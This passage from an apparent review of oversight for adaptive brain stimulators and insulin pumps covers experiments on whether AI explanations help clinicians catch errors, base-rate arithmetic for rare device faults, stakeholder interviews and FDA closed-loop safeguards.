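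The explanations probably contributed little to this success. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704 when it was safe), but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to confirm a difference. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often. They may simply have compared the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen. Every doctor saw explanations in every case, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them.

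### Readable models and strange apartments

The previous section argued for rules that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such rules help users catch mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw its formula, a weighted sum of two or eight features, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

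People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The experiments also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

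In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, seeing the formula made participants worse at this again, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

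The formula was still useful for finding errors in advance. The researchers read it, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the strange apartment around that flaw. An engineer with a week to look for weaknesses can benefit from a readable rule in ways that a user with half a minute to estimate a price cannot. The experiments therefore weaken the idea that showing the rule to a patient or a busy clinician will help them oversee an implant better, but they do not undermine the case for readable rules in implants.

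### Trials and reviews since 2025

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

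Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. The model also gave more correct diagnoses with the step-by-step prompts (80%) than with the plain ones (75%). An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favored the step-by-step format, but when the team kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect.

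Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated the two effects more clearly, though with an everyday task. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. A language model advised each person on 16 cars and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
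|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow correct advice, which raised their overall accuracy. They did not help people reject wrong advice, and the small drop in the second row could easily be chance. The drop was clearer when people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. They followed correct advice about five points more often but rejected wrong advice about six points less often. When the two verdicts agreed, people took this as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

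None of the four groups in this experiment reached 67% accuracy, although following the advice every time would have given 75%. People who cannot tell good advice from bad do best on average by following a machine that is more accurate than they are, so automation bias may not simply be laziness or gullibility. But people who always follow the machine provide no protection when it is wrong.

Some evidence is more favorable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes an experiment with radiology reports in which some people who had answered incorrectly on their own switched to the correct answer after reading an explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The explanation may have prompted them to think again. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study, examined by an expert group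 that the British medicines regulator convened, in which explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy. The group was also concerned that clinicians relied too heavily on the AI.

Reviews also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In two other comparisons, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in it, which is the desired effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions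 and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Larger sets of experiments outside medicine had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing. Another meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By late 2026, there was fair evidence that explanations can help people accept correct advice, at least on some tasks. The evidence that they help people catch wrong advice was much weaker, and no manufacturer should count on this benefit without testing its own explanations on the people who will use them.

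### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, a quarter or more of the advice was wrong. A device that made so many serious errors would not stay on the market. When errors are rare, even a fairly good overseer is wrong most of the times they reject a decision.

Suppose that a device makes 1,000 decisions and 5 are wrong. An overseer catches 70% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct decisions. They catch 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 errors on average and reject 995 × 0.10 = 99.5 correct decisions. The share of overrides that are justified is:

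3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 99.5) = 3.4%

The overseer has prevented 3.5 errors and made 99.5 unnecessary interventions, or about 28 for each error prevented. This may be worthwhile if an error could be fatal and an intervention only returns a stimulator to a safe fixed level, but it is not worthwhile if each unnecessary intervention withholds insulin that the patient needs.

The next table shows what would happen with other overseers, again with 5 errors in 1,000 decisions.

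| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | Justified overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, rejects 10% of correct decisions | 3.5 | 99.5 | 3.4% |
| Catches every error, still rejects 10% | 5 | 99.5 | 4.8% |
| Catches 70%, rejects only 1% | 3.5 | 10 | 26% |
| Performs like the doctors in Festor and colleagues | 4.2 | 289 | 1.4% |

An explanation that helped the overseer catch every error would barely change the share of justified overrides. One that prevented most of the unnecessary rejections would change it a great deal. The doctors' row shows how much the error rate matters. In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so about 59% of the doctors' rejections were justified. With the same skill and 5 errors in 1,000, the figure would be 1.4%. (Doctors disagree about doses in sepsis, so some of their rejections of "safe" doses may have been reasonable.)

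At the same error rate, an insulin algorithm that makes 288 decisions a day would make between one and two wrong ones. The first overseer in the table would catch one of them and reject about 29 correct decisions every day. A stimulator that changed its current 5,000 times a day would be impossible to check this way. At ten seconds per change, the review would take almost 14 hours and lead to nearly 500 unnecessary rejections.

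After a few days of overrides that turned out to be mistakes, a sensible person would stop overriding the device, and would then miss its real errors too. More accurate devices make this problem worse, because the overseer has fewer errors to find and less practice finding them.

The calculation treats each decision as a separate event, but a device's errors often come in runs. A faulty glucose sensor can distort every dose for hours, and a badly chosen threshold can keep a stimulator's current too low for weeks. An overseer can therefore look for patterns instead of judging single decisions. Suppose a clinic reviews weekly summaries, and 5 weeks in every 100 contain a lasting fault. If the clinic again flags 70% of the faulty cases and 10% of the normal ones, it would flag 3.5 faulty weeks and 9.5 normal ones, so 27% of the flagged weeks would contain a fault. For this task, the clinic would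 need to know why the current had been low all week, and an explanation of a single increase would be of little use.

### From a screen to an implant

In all these experiments, people saw the machine's advice before anything happened to a patient, and the researchers asked them for a decision every time. An implant acts without prior approval, so the person overseeing it must decide, without a prompt, that something in the past few hours or weeks deserves attention. The typical failure is therefore an error of omission, which most of these experiments were not designed to measure. The doctors who stopped 83% of unsafe doses might have stopped far fewer if nobody had asked them about each one.

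They had also just examined the patient and chosen a dose themselves. Someone with adaptive DBS does not know what current they would have chosen at that moment, and could not check the device's choice against the brain signal the way a radiologist can look at an X-ray again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

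Other differences favor the people overseeing an implant. Patients feel some of the device's mistakes, whereas a radiologist in an experiment may never learn which answers were wrong. If a fault lasts, the patient has many chances to notice it, and a clinician reviewing the records later can take their time. The clinician can also test a suspicion by pausing the adaptive mode, while participants in these studies had no comparable way to test a doubtful diagnosis. But these advantages are weaker for the changes in mood and judgment described earlier.

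The experiments probably overestimate how well people would catch an implant's individual errors, and they don't show how well people would catch lasting faults. Their results apply more directly to a clinician who reviews suggested settings on a screen before loading them into a device. They also apply fairly well to mealtime insulin when the user can see and change the suggested dose.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports the experiment closest in subject to insulin pumps. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records without help, with a dose suggested by an AI, and with a suggested dose plus an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel. Because a clinician still made each decision, this study, too, could not test whether anyone would notice that an automatic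 system had been giving wrong doses.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether explanations help people discover that an adaptive device has already been acting wrongly. A first experiment could avoid risk to patients by having clinicians review several weeks of recorded data from stimulators or insulin pumps, most of it normal. Researchers would insert a few realistic faults, such as movement noise that raises the current or a sensor that drifts upward. One group would see the usual log, a second a fuller log, a third the fuller log with explanations, and a fourth the fuller log with warnings about unusual inputs. Without the second group, the researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the explanations or from the extra data.

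The main results would be the share of faults that clinicians found, the share of normal periods they wrongly blamed on the device, and whether they chose a change that would have fixed the problem. The faults would have to be rare, because clinicians who expect one in every third record will search much harder than in an ordinary clinic.

A second experiment would have to involve patients at home, because only they can show how long it takes to notice a problem nobody has pointed out. With their consent, a clinician could introduce a slightly unsuitable threshold on an undisclosed date, keep the stimulation current within limits already tested for that patient, and restore the old threshold after a few days. Half of the patients would receive explanations of what the device was doing. If 50% noticed the change without explanations and 70% noticed it with them, researchers would need about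 90 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the main group in the ADAPT-PD trial had 68 people in total. It would be easier to start with automated insulin delivery, which has far more users, who already check their readings every day.

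## What do clinicians and patients say they need to know?

Until somebody runs experiments like these, developers deciding what to show clinicians and patients mostly have to ask them. Interviews are good at uncovering worries and practical obstacles, such as the router cable that stopped some RNS patients from uploading data at home. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because clinicians may want a chart that wouldn't help them catch a fault, or may not ask for a useful one because they have never seen it used.

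### Twenty clinicians

Schopp, Starke and Ienca, who found explanation methods in only 9% of neurotechnology studies, also interviewed clinicians who work with closed-loop devices. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland.

Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a neural network. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque but were open to using them. Some pointed out that conventional DBS helps patients although nobody fully understands how it works. One clinician repeatedly stressed that engineers do need to understand the algorithm so they can validate it and find errors.

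The clinicians cared more about what the device would do. Eleven expressed their strongest concerns about its outputs, including whether they were safe and would benefit patients. Seven wanted clearly defined safety boundaries, for example to prevent a harmful change in stimulation while a patient was driving. The other 13 may well want boundaries too, since these numbers include only the clinicians who raised each subject in conversations that averaged 34 minutes.

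Four also doubted that training data could represent the full range of patients' symptoms, since tremor alone varies widely. Three wanted access to the raw data behind a decision. Disclosing the algorithm would not solve the problem raised by one clinician, who said that without immediate access to the source data, "we are a bit in a black box situation".

Only three clinicians brought up formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the most important inputs, without being asked. One interview suggests that these methods could still be useful to clinicians. In it, a clinician described a project in which a hormone level was statistically significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level stood in for a drug that only very sick patients received.

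A model like this can be accurate on the data used to develop it, because it identifies the sickest patients by their treatment. If another hospital gave the same drug to people with milder illness, the model might rate them as very sick too. To catch the problem, somebody had to see that the hormone mattered to the prediction, which a ranking of inputs can show, and also know who took the drug, which a clinician can explain. As with the apartment formula, this supports studying the model during development more than showing a ranking during an appointment.

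Schopp and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have asked for so little explanation partly because closed-loop devices still use little AI. They also point out that the inputs are unfamiliar. Most doctors know what high blood pressure means for a patient, but few are trained to read the brain's electrical rhythms. Doctors who are told that a device made a decision because of "high beta power" may therefore also need to be told what that means.

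The clinicians were more likely to trust a system when its recommendations matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". But agreement is a poor test of whether a recommendation is right, because a doctor and a machine can independently make the same mistake, as sometimes happened with the Spanish family doctors. Relying on agreement also makes doctors less likely to trust correct recommendations they would not have thought of, which may be the most valuable kind.

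### The people who build the devices

*Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 15 of 23 researchers working on adaptive DBS raised concerns about automatic adjustment and programming. Some feared that patients would be unaware of inappropriate changes in stimulation because the changes happen automatically. One imagined a device that mistook a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania and adjusted the stimulation until the patient was depressed again. Another wondered when a clinician should step in if the system is supposed to be autonomous.

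One researcher suggested that the device could alert patients before it turned itself down, so that they could override the change. Current stimulators give no such alert. Alerts would suit only slow or infrequent changes, because patients would soon learn to ignore them in the fast single-threshold mode.

The researchers disagreed about how much control patients should get along with this information. Some were reluctant to give control to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, because their electrodes can stimulate the brain's reward circuit and they might overuse them. These researchers were more comfortable giving control to people with tremor, whose electrodes are elsewhere.

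van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues (2024), in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, held focus groups with 19 developers of implants for hearing, vision and speech. They emphasized accuracy and reliability above all. For example, a hearing implant that filtered out the sound of an approaching car could get its user killed.

The developers also identified a problem with visual implants, which convert camera images into patterns of artificial light spots in the user's vision. Users can learn the limits of simple software that outlines the edges of objects, but they may find it harder to work out what an AI system tends to leave out when it selects what matters in the scene. An explanation of one image would not help much, because users need to know what kinds of things the system misses. They can learn that only if the misses follow a recognizable pattern.

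For *AI-driven neural implants for vision and hearing* (2025), van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues interviewed 11 current, former or potential users of these implants. They generally welcomed automation, partly because it would save them from constantly changing settings by hand, but they also wanted to override wrong predictions and teach the device their preferences. One potential user of a visual implant compared the device to a guide dog that sometimes wrongly thinks it knows where its owner wants to go. A cochlear implant user pointed out that traffic noise matters when crossing a street but not when sitting at a café beside it.

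### How much control patients want

The amount of control patients want over a device can change after they have lived with it. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease how much control they wanted over their stimulator's settings. They asked before surgery and again three and six months after it. The desire for control fell significantly, although the researchers had expected it to grow.

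The table shows what 39 of the patients said in the interviews. They could express more than one wish, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Wish | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the settings themselves | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Share control with the clinical team | 46% | 33% | 49% |
| No control beyond switching on and off | 54% | 59% | 77% |

Over the same months, the patients came to feel more in control of their lives. Those whose sense of control grew more tended to lose more of their desire to control the stimulator, but the correlation was weak (−0.31). Many were happy to leave the settings to experts they trusted, as long as those experts listened. "She knows the technology, but she doesn't know how I feel," one patient said of the person who programmed the stimulator.

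These patients had fixed stimulation and could only switch it on or off. Before surgery, some had said the on-off switch gave them no control, but by the end of the study they felt it gave them primary control. Part of this shift may reflect a change in what they meant by control. Patients also explained their preference by saying that they trusted the team and that the stimulator was working well. Either could change if the device began to cause trouble. Stecher missed being able to make small adjustments when his device was working poorly for him. If a clinic gives patients only as much control as they want while the device is working well, they could have too little when problems arise.

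People deciding whether to try adaptive DBS seem to think mostly about their symptoms. In *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 participants in adaptive DBS trials, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to take part. Of the 41 participants and caregivers, 27 mentioned hoping for relief from symptoms and only five mentioned the benefits of the new technology. Those who declined gave mainly practical reasons, though some did not want to be among the first to try the technology.

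Eleven participants and caregivers valued being in a research study, largely because researchers would monitor the patient closely. Their answers show that some patients expected other people's attention to protect them, but someone who receives the same treatment in ordinary care may get fewer appointments. The answers do not show that patients are indifferent to how the device works, because the interviewers had asked why people joined or declined.

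### Help with reading the data

People who use automated insulin delivery can see far more of their data than people with brain implants. *What training and support do people need* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 adults in Scotland who had used one commercial system for six to 12 months. On average, they had lived with type 1 diabetes for almost 30 years and had used insulin pumps for nearly eight.

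Even with this experience, they wanted help reviewing data and adjusting the system's settings. One feared going down "a massive rabbit hole" if they analyzed the data alone, and valued having someone else review it too. Another trusted the staff's suggestions because a staff member had spent half an hour looking at that person's own results. Users also needed help to unlearn old habits and let the system do more, which fits Boughton and colleagues' warning about unnecessary manual doses.

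All of these users had completed online training with a quiz and attended a group session, and research staff reviewed their data at scheduled visits. A clinic that provided the same charts without that support might get worse results. These users did not have enough time and skill to interpret the data, and more data would not fix that.

Users can also come to trust a device before they have much evidence that it is reliable. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes young people using a system that does not require them to request insulin at meals. Some trusted it "straight away", while others needed days or weeks to be convinced that it was accurate. The first day includes only a few meals, and users learn little about rare sensor faults even from several good weeks, so they need to hear about those faults from someone else.

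Comparable interviews about commercial adaptive DBS are scarce. Busch and colleagues studied eight patients, of whom only three had a significant individual improvement in well-being and movement. Six kept the adaptive mode, so at least three of them kept it without such an improvement. They may have noticed benefits that the ratings missed, or hoped that the mode would work better in time. The ratings do not show what these patients wanted to know about the device's decisions.

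### Implants as epistemic authorities

A person may stop checking a device because they trust it more than their own judgment. In philosophy, a source is an epistemic authority for someone who thinks relying on it puts them in a better position to know about a subject. According to one argument, implants that predict events such as seizures can become epistemic authorities for their users.

The argument does not require the user to understand the implant. Suppose a dog has always sensed its owner's seizures in advance. The dog is not an expert and cannot give reasons, but it is still sensible for the owner to sit down when it barks. Someone with an opaque implant can likewise treat a warning as a good reason to act. But the definition of an authority depends only on what the user thinks, so an unreliable device can also count as one.

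Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six Australians from the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. A handheld display warned patients so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe, but the implant did not treat the seizures. Four of the six gained confidence. One of them came to see the device as part of herself ("it became me") and felt she could bake and bathe safely. Another patient ignored the warnings and carried on as before. A third, who had never thought of herself as epileptic, said the device was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control and became depressed.

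The interviews show that the same kind of information can reassure one patient and distress another, but they cannot show which interviewees judged the device correctly. A user who loses trust after a few wrong predictions early on may stop giving the device feedback, which can make later predictions worse.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an authority's word. Linda Zagzebski argues that it should replace a person's own reasons for a belief. Katherine Dormandy objects that this discards evidence, and argues that people should add the authority's word to what they already know.

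Suppose a woman's implant indicates a low risk of seizure, and 1% of such readings are followed by a seizure within the hour. She is about to take a bath when she gets an odd feeling that is 20 times as common before her seizures as at other times. If the feeling adds information that the implant lacks, the odds of a seizure rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a risk of about 17%. She should not get into the bath, but she would if she ignored the feeling and relied on the implant. If the feeling were only 1.5 times as common before seizures, the risk would be about 1.5%, and ignoring the feeling would matter much less.

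To decide well, a patient needs to know how often the device is wrong and how reliable her own warning signs are. Her clinic could estimate both by comparing her diary with the implant's recordings, and it wouldn't need to explain individual predictions to do so.

Unlike these advisory implants, adaptive devices act whether or not the user pays attention. A patient who leaves the pause button alone may be deferring to the device or may not have noticed anything. To find out whether a patient trusts the device too much, a clinician has to ask what would make the patient press the button.

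Users may also blame themselves for a device's mistakes. *Consent in flux* discusses interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces, who tended to hold themselves responsible when the interface made an error. One got cross with themselves for apparently not concentrating. Concentration does affect how well these interfaces work, so this user may sometimes have been right. But users who blame themselves for every error have little reason to report a fault.

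### A dashboard for clinicians

In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) base a design on the clinician interviews. They define "clinically meaningful explainability" as a system's ability to give clinicians and patients explanations they can interpret, act on and use in clinical reasoning. An explanation of a suggested DBS setting would identify the patient data behind the suggestion, describe how similar settings had worked before, and cover the likely benefit and the safety considerations. It would not need to describe every step of the calculation.

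The proposed NeuroXplain system would add a dashboard to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant that can run simple learned classifiers, and would give different users different information.

| User | What NeuroXplain would provide |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Brain signals with timestamps, the patient's activity, available symptom data and current settings, plus the evidence, possible side effects and expected benefit of a suggested change |
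| Technician | A choice of models, with their parameters and outputs |
| Patient | The status of the treatment in plain language, and a way to switch the device off |

NeuroXplain is only a proposal. The published picture of the dashboard shows dummy data, and the paper reports no test with clinicians or patients. One of its authors works for Boston Consulting Group, which funded that author's doctoral scholarship, and another sits on the ethics board of a company that makes brain-recording earbuds.

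The most promising feature is the combined record of brain signals, activity and stimulation. If the beta reading rose whenever a patient started walking, a clinician could suspect movement noise and test for it. But the implant would have to save much more data than commercial stimulators do. At 250 samples a second, one channel produces 21.6 million samples a day, whereas the Percept's home record contains 144 ten-minute averages for each day. An estimate of a new setting's benefit would be harder to provide because it requires results from enough similar patients.

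The design also focuses on recommendations that a clinician reviews at an appointment. These are easier to oversee than changes a device makes to the current at home, where the dashboard could help only after the change. Clinicians would label each recommendation "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and developers could use the labels to retrain the model. The labels might have exposed the hormone problem early. They could also train the model to repeat clinicians' mistakes, unless developers checked the labels against what happened to patients.

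Schopp and colleagues want developers to test whether explanations improve understanding, decisions and patient outcomes. They list confidence in a decision as a possible measure, but people can become more confident without catching more errors, so confidence alone would be a poor measure of safety.

Patients would get the least from the dashboard, although the paper cites evidence that they want more explanation than clinicians do. One clinician in the earlier interviews guessed that information about the AI and its training data was irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. That may be true of training data, but patients may want to know what their own device has been doing, as Zhu and Marathe's interviewees did. A short record of when the stimulation changed could help a patient connect a new symptom with a change. Turning off stimulation completely can bring Parkinson's symptoms back, so a pause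 button like the one on the Percept's handset would often be safer than an off switch.

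## Can a device be safe if nobody understands its decisions?

Like many treatments, conventional DBS helps patients although nobody fully understands why. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without being sure why it helps. If trials can show that a drug is safe even when nobody knows how it works, perhaps tests can do the same for a device whose decisions nobody can follow.

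### The case for tested reliability

Plausible explanations can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. More of them developed cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

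Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) draw a similar lesson for AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They doubt that current explanation methods can justify decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to make a model safe. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard attribute a stronger view to several authors, who have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice" because it is likely to reduce accuracy.

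Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why tests can be enough for belief. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Their example is an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They give four kinds of evidence that such a program is reliable:

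- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its outputs with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: developers check whether a result depends on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Track record: earlier projects that used similar methods succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods don't solve the problem of opacity, because the doctor needs a reason to trust the second algorithm that explains the first, and it may be just as opaque. This is a strong argument against relying on a separate explanation program, but it applies much less to a model that people can read directly, such as the threshold rule in adaptive DBS.

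Durán and Jongsma write that a reliable result justifies a belief but does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want humans to decide what to do with each result.

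An adaptive device leaves out that step because it acts on its result immediately. People therefore have to deliberate beforehand, when they choose the target, the limits and what the device should do if the signal is unclear. They also have to decide which kind of mistake is worse. For a stimulator, that might mean deciding whether an afternoon of stiffness is worse than one of involuntary movements.

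### What a reliability figure leaves out

A device can be highly reliable on average and still be dangerous if its errors cluster. Suppose an insulin algorithm makes a sound decision 99.9% of the time. At 288 decisions a day, it makes about 105 bad ones a year. If these are scattered, each affects five minutes of treatment and probably does little harm. If they all come in a row, the user gets the wrong dose for almost nine hours, perhaps while asleep.

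Trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. If a harm affects a fraction r of users, a trial with n participants has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of having no cases. This chance is 5% when r is roughly 3 ÷ n, so a trial with no cases can't reasonably rule out risks below that level. In the trial behind the first automated insulin system, 123 people used the closed loop for three months without a serious adverse event. By itself, that result is compatible with a risk as high as about 2.4% every three months. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, the trial would have needed about 30,000 participants and no cases.

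Conditions can also change after testing. Marks, Piper and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, warn designers against assuming that the body is stable. Daily, weekly and monthly rhythms can shift the normal range of a brain signal, so a short test may miss part of that range. A system's reliability can also depend on where it is used. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

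Even evidence for the rule a device follows may not apply to the device itself. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the example of a clinical study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour according to a fixed table. A device could follow the same table but update the infusion far more often. Because the study did not test these faster updates, the manufacturer would have to consider how they might affect patients.

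Another objection is that patients may be owed reasons. In their reply to Durán and Jongsma, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the pair's arguments compelling but still see grounds for fear. They stress the difference between a justified belief and a justified action. Hatherley and colleagues add that a model's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a more accurate model may do less good in practice.

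Durán and Jongsma argue that patients mainly need to discuss the available treatments, the risks and their own values. A doctor can have that conversation without being able to explain the algorithm. This is persuasive for a choice made at an appointment, but less satisfying for someone who has just had a bad week with an implant and wants to know what happened. That person may not need the full calculation, but the device's average reliability does not explain their bad week.

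Testing can replace an understanding of how a device reaches each decision, but people still need to know what the tests covered. A device that nobody can explain may still be acceptably safe if someone knows the conditions in which it works, and if either the device or a person can detect when those conditions no longer hold.

### Six safeguards

The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices is not binding. The agency says that parts of the guidance may apply to implants, but that long-term use raises further questions. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss it with the agency. In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) apply the guidance to devices that stimulate the nervous system. Several of them work for device makers, and the FDA took no part in the paper.

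One worked example is spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain. Electrodes beside the spinal cord send pulses that activate nerve fibers, and nearby electrodes record the fibers' combined electrical response. The spinal cord shifts when the patient coughs or changes posture, so the same current can activate more or fewer fibers from moment to moment. The closed-loop version measures the response to a pulse, compares it with a target and adjusts the next pulse.

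The simplest safeguard is a limit on the treatment. The FDA suggests limits on the amount at any moment, on how fast it changes and on the total over time, including treatment the body has not yet responded to. The total matters because small errors add up. Suppose someone needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour and the pump can deliver at most 2. If the sensor reads too high for three hours, the pump can give 3 × (2 − 0.8) = 3.6 units too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 milligrams per deciliter, the excess could lower it by 180, which could be fatal. If the pump were also limited to one extra unit in any three hours, the excess could lower glucose by only 50. RNS also limits treatment, with at most five rounds of stimulation per detected event and a maximum number of stimulated events per day, set by the physician.

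The device can also check its signal before acting on it. In the spinal cord example, airport scanners, shop theft detectors and induction cooktops can all disturb the recording. A negative response size is physically impossible, so it must be an error. Marks and colleagues call these tests "trust checks". They work best when errors produce implausible readings, but a glucose reading of 180 is plausible even if the true level is 110.

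If a check fails, the device can fall back to a constant setting, but this is hard to design. RNS suspends both detection and stimulation after certain faults, whereas a spinal stimulator may hold the last current that worked. That current may feel too strong if the patient then moves and the spinal cord shifts closer to the electrodes. The designer must also decide how long the checks have to pass before the automatic mode resumes, so that the device doesn't keep switching back and forth. The FDA wants the user to be told that the mode has changed and why, and wants designers to allow for the user's reaction time.

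Automation can hide a problem by keeping an alarm from sounding. Suppose a hospital device holds a patient's blood pressure steady with a drug. The patient is bleeding internally, so the device gives four times the dose it gave an hour ago. The blood pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. Without the device, a nurse would have noticed the falling pressure or the need for a higher dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices also show current and past treatment, with alarms where necessary, and warn users when a device has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

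Staged activation means giving the device more freedom gradually. The FDA does not set out a full staged process, but it recommends entrance criteria, which are conditions that must be met before automatic treatment starts. A clinic could go further by first having the device calculate settings without delivering them, then allowing a narrow range of current, and then a wider one. The first stage can reveal a badly chosen threshold, but not how the body responds to the changes. Closed loops can also become unstable, with each correction provoking another, and this appears only when the loop is running.

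Remote monitoring lets someone find problems between appointments. The FDA recommends that devices log their settings, mode changes, user inputs and clinicians' interventions, so that investigators can look for the cause of a harm. These logs protect patients only if someone has the time to read them and the authority to act. Marks and colleagues suggest that software analyzing data from many RNS patients could warn of hazards that a single clinic might miss.

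The table relates these safeguards to the four things a person must know to prevent harm: that something is wrong, that the device is the cause, which action would help, and what that action will do.

| Safeguard | Knowledge it replaces | Knowledge people still need |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | That something is wrong, when treatment would otherwise go past the limit | The effects of treatment at both ends of the range, learned in advance |
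| Signal checks | That the device's sensor is the cause, if the fault is recognizable | That something is wrong when a false reading looks normal |
| Fallback setting | Which action to take first | What the constant setting will do, and when to change it |
| Alarms | That something is wrong | The cause, the right action and its effects |
| Staged activation | The effects of the full range, because the clinic tests them gradually | What harm would look like at each stage, including slow changes in mood |
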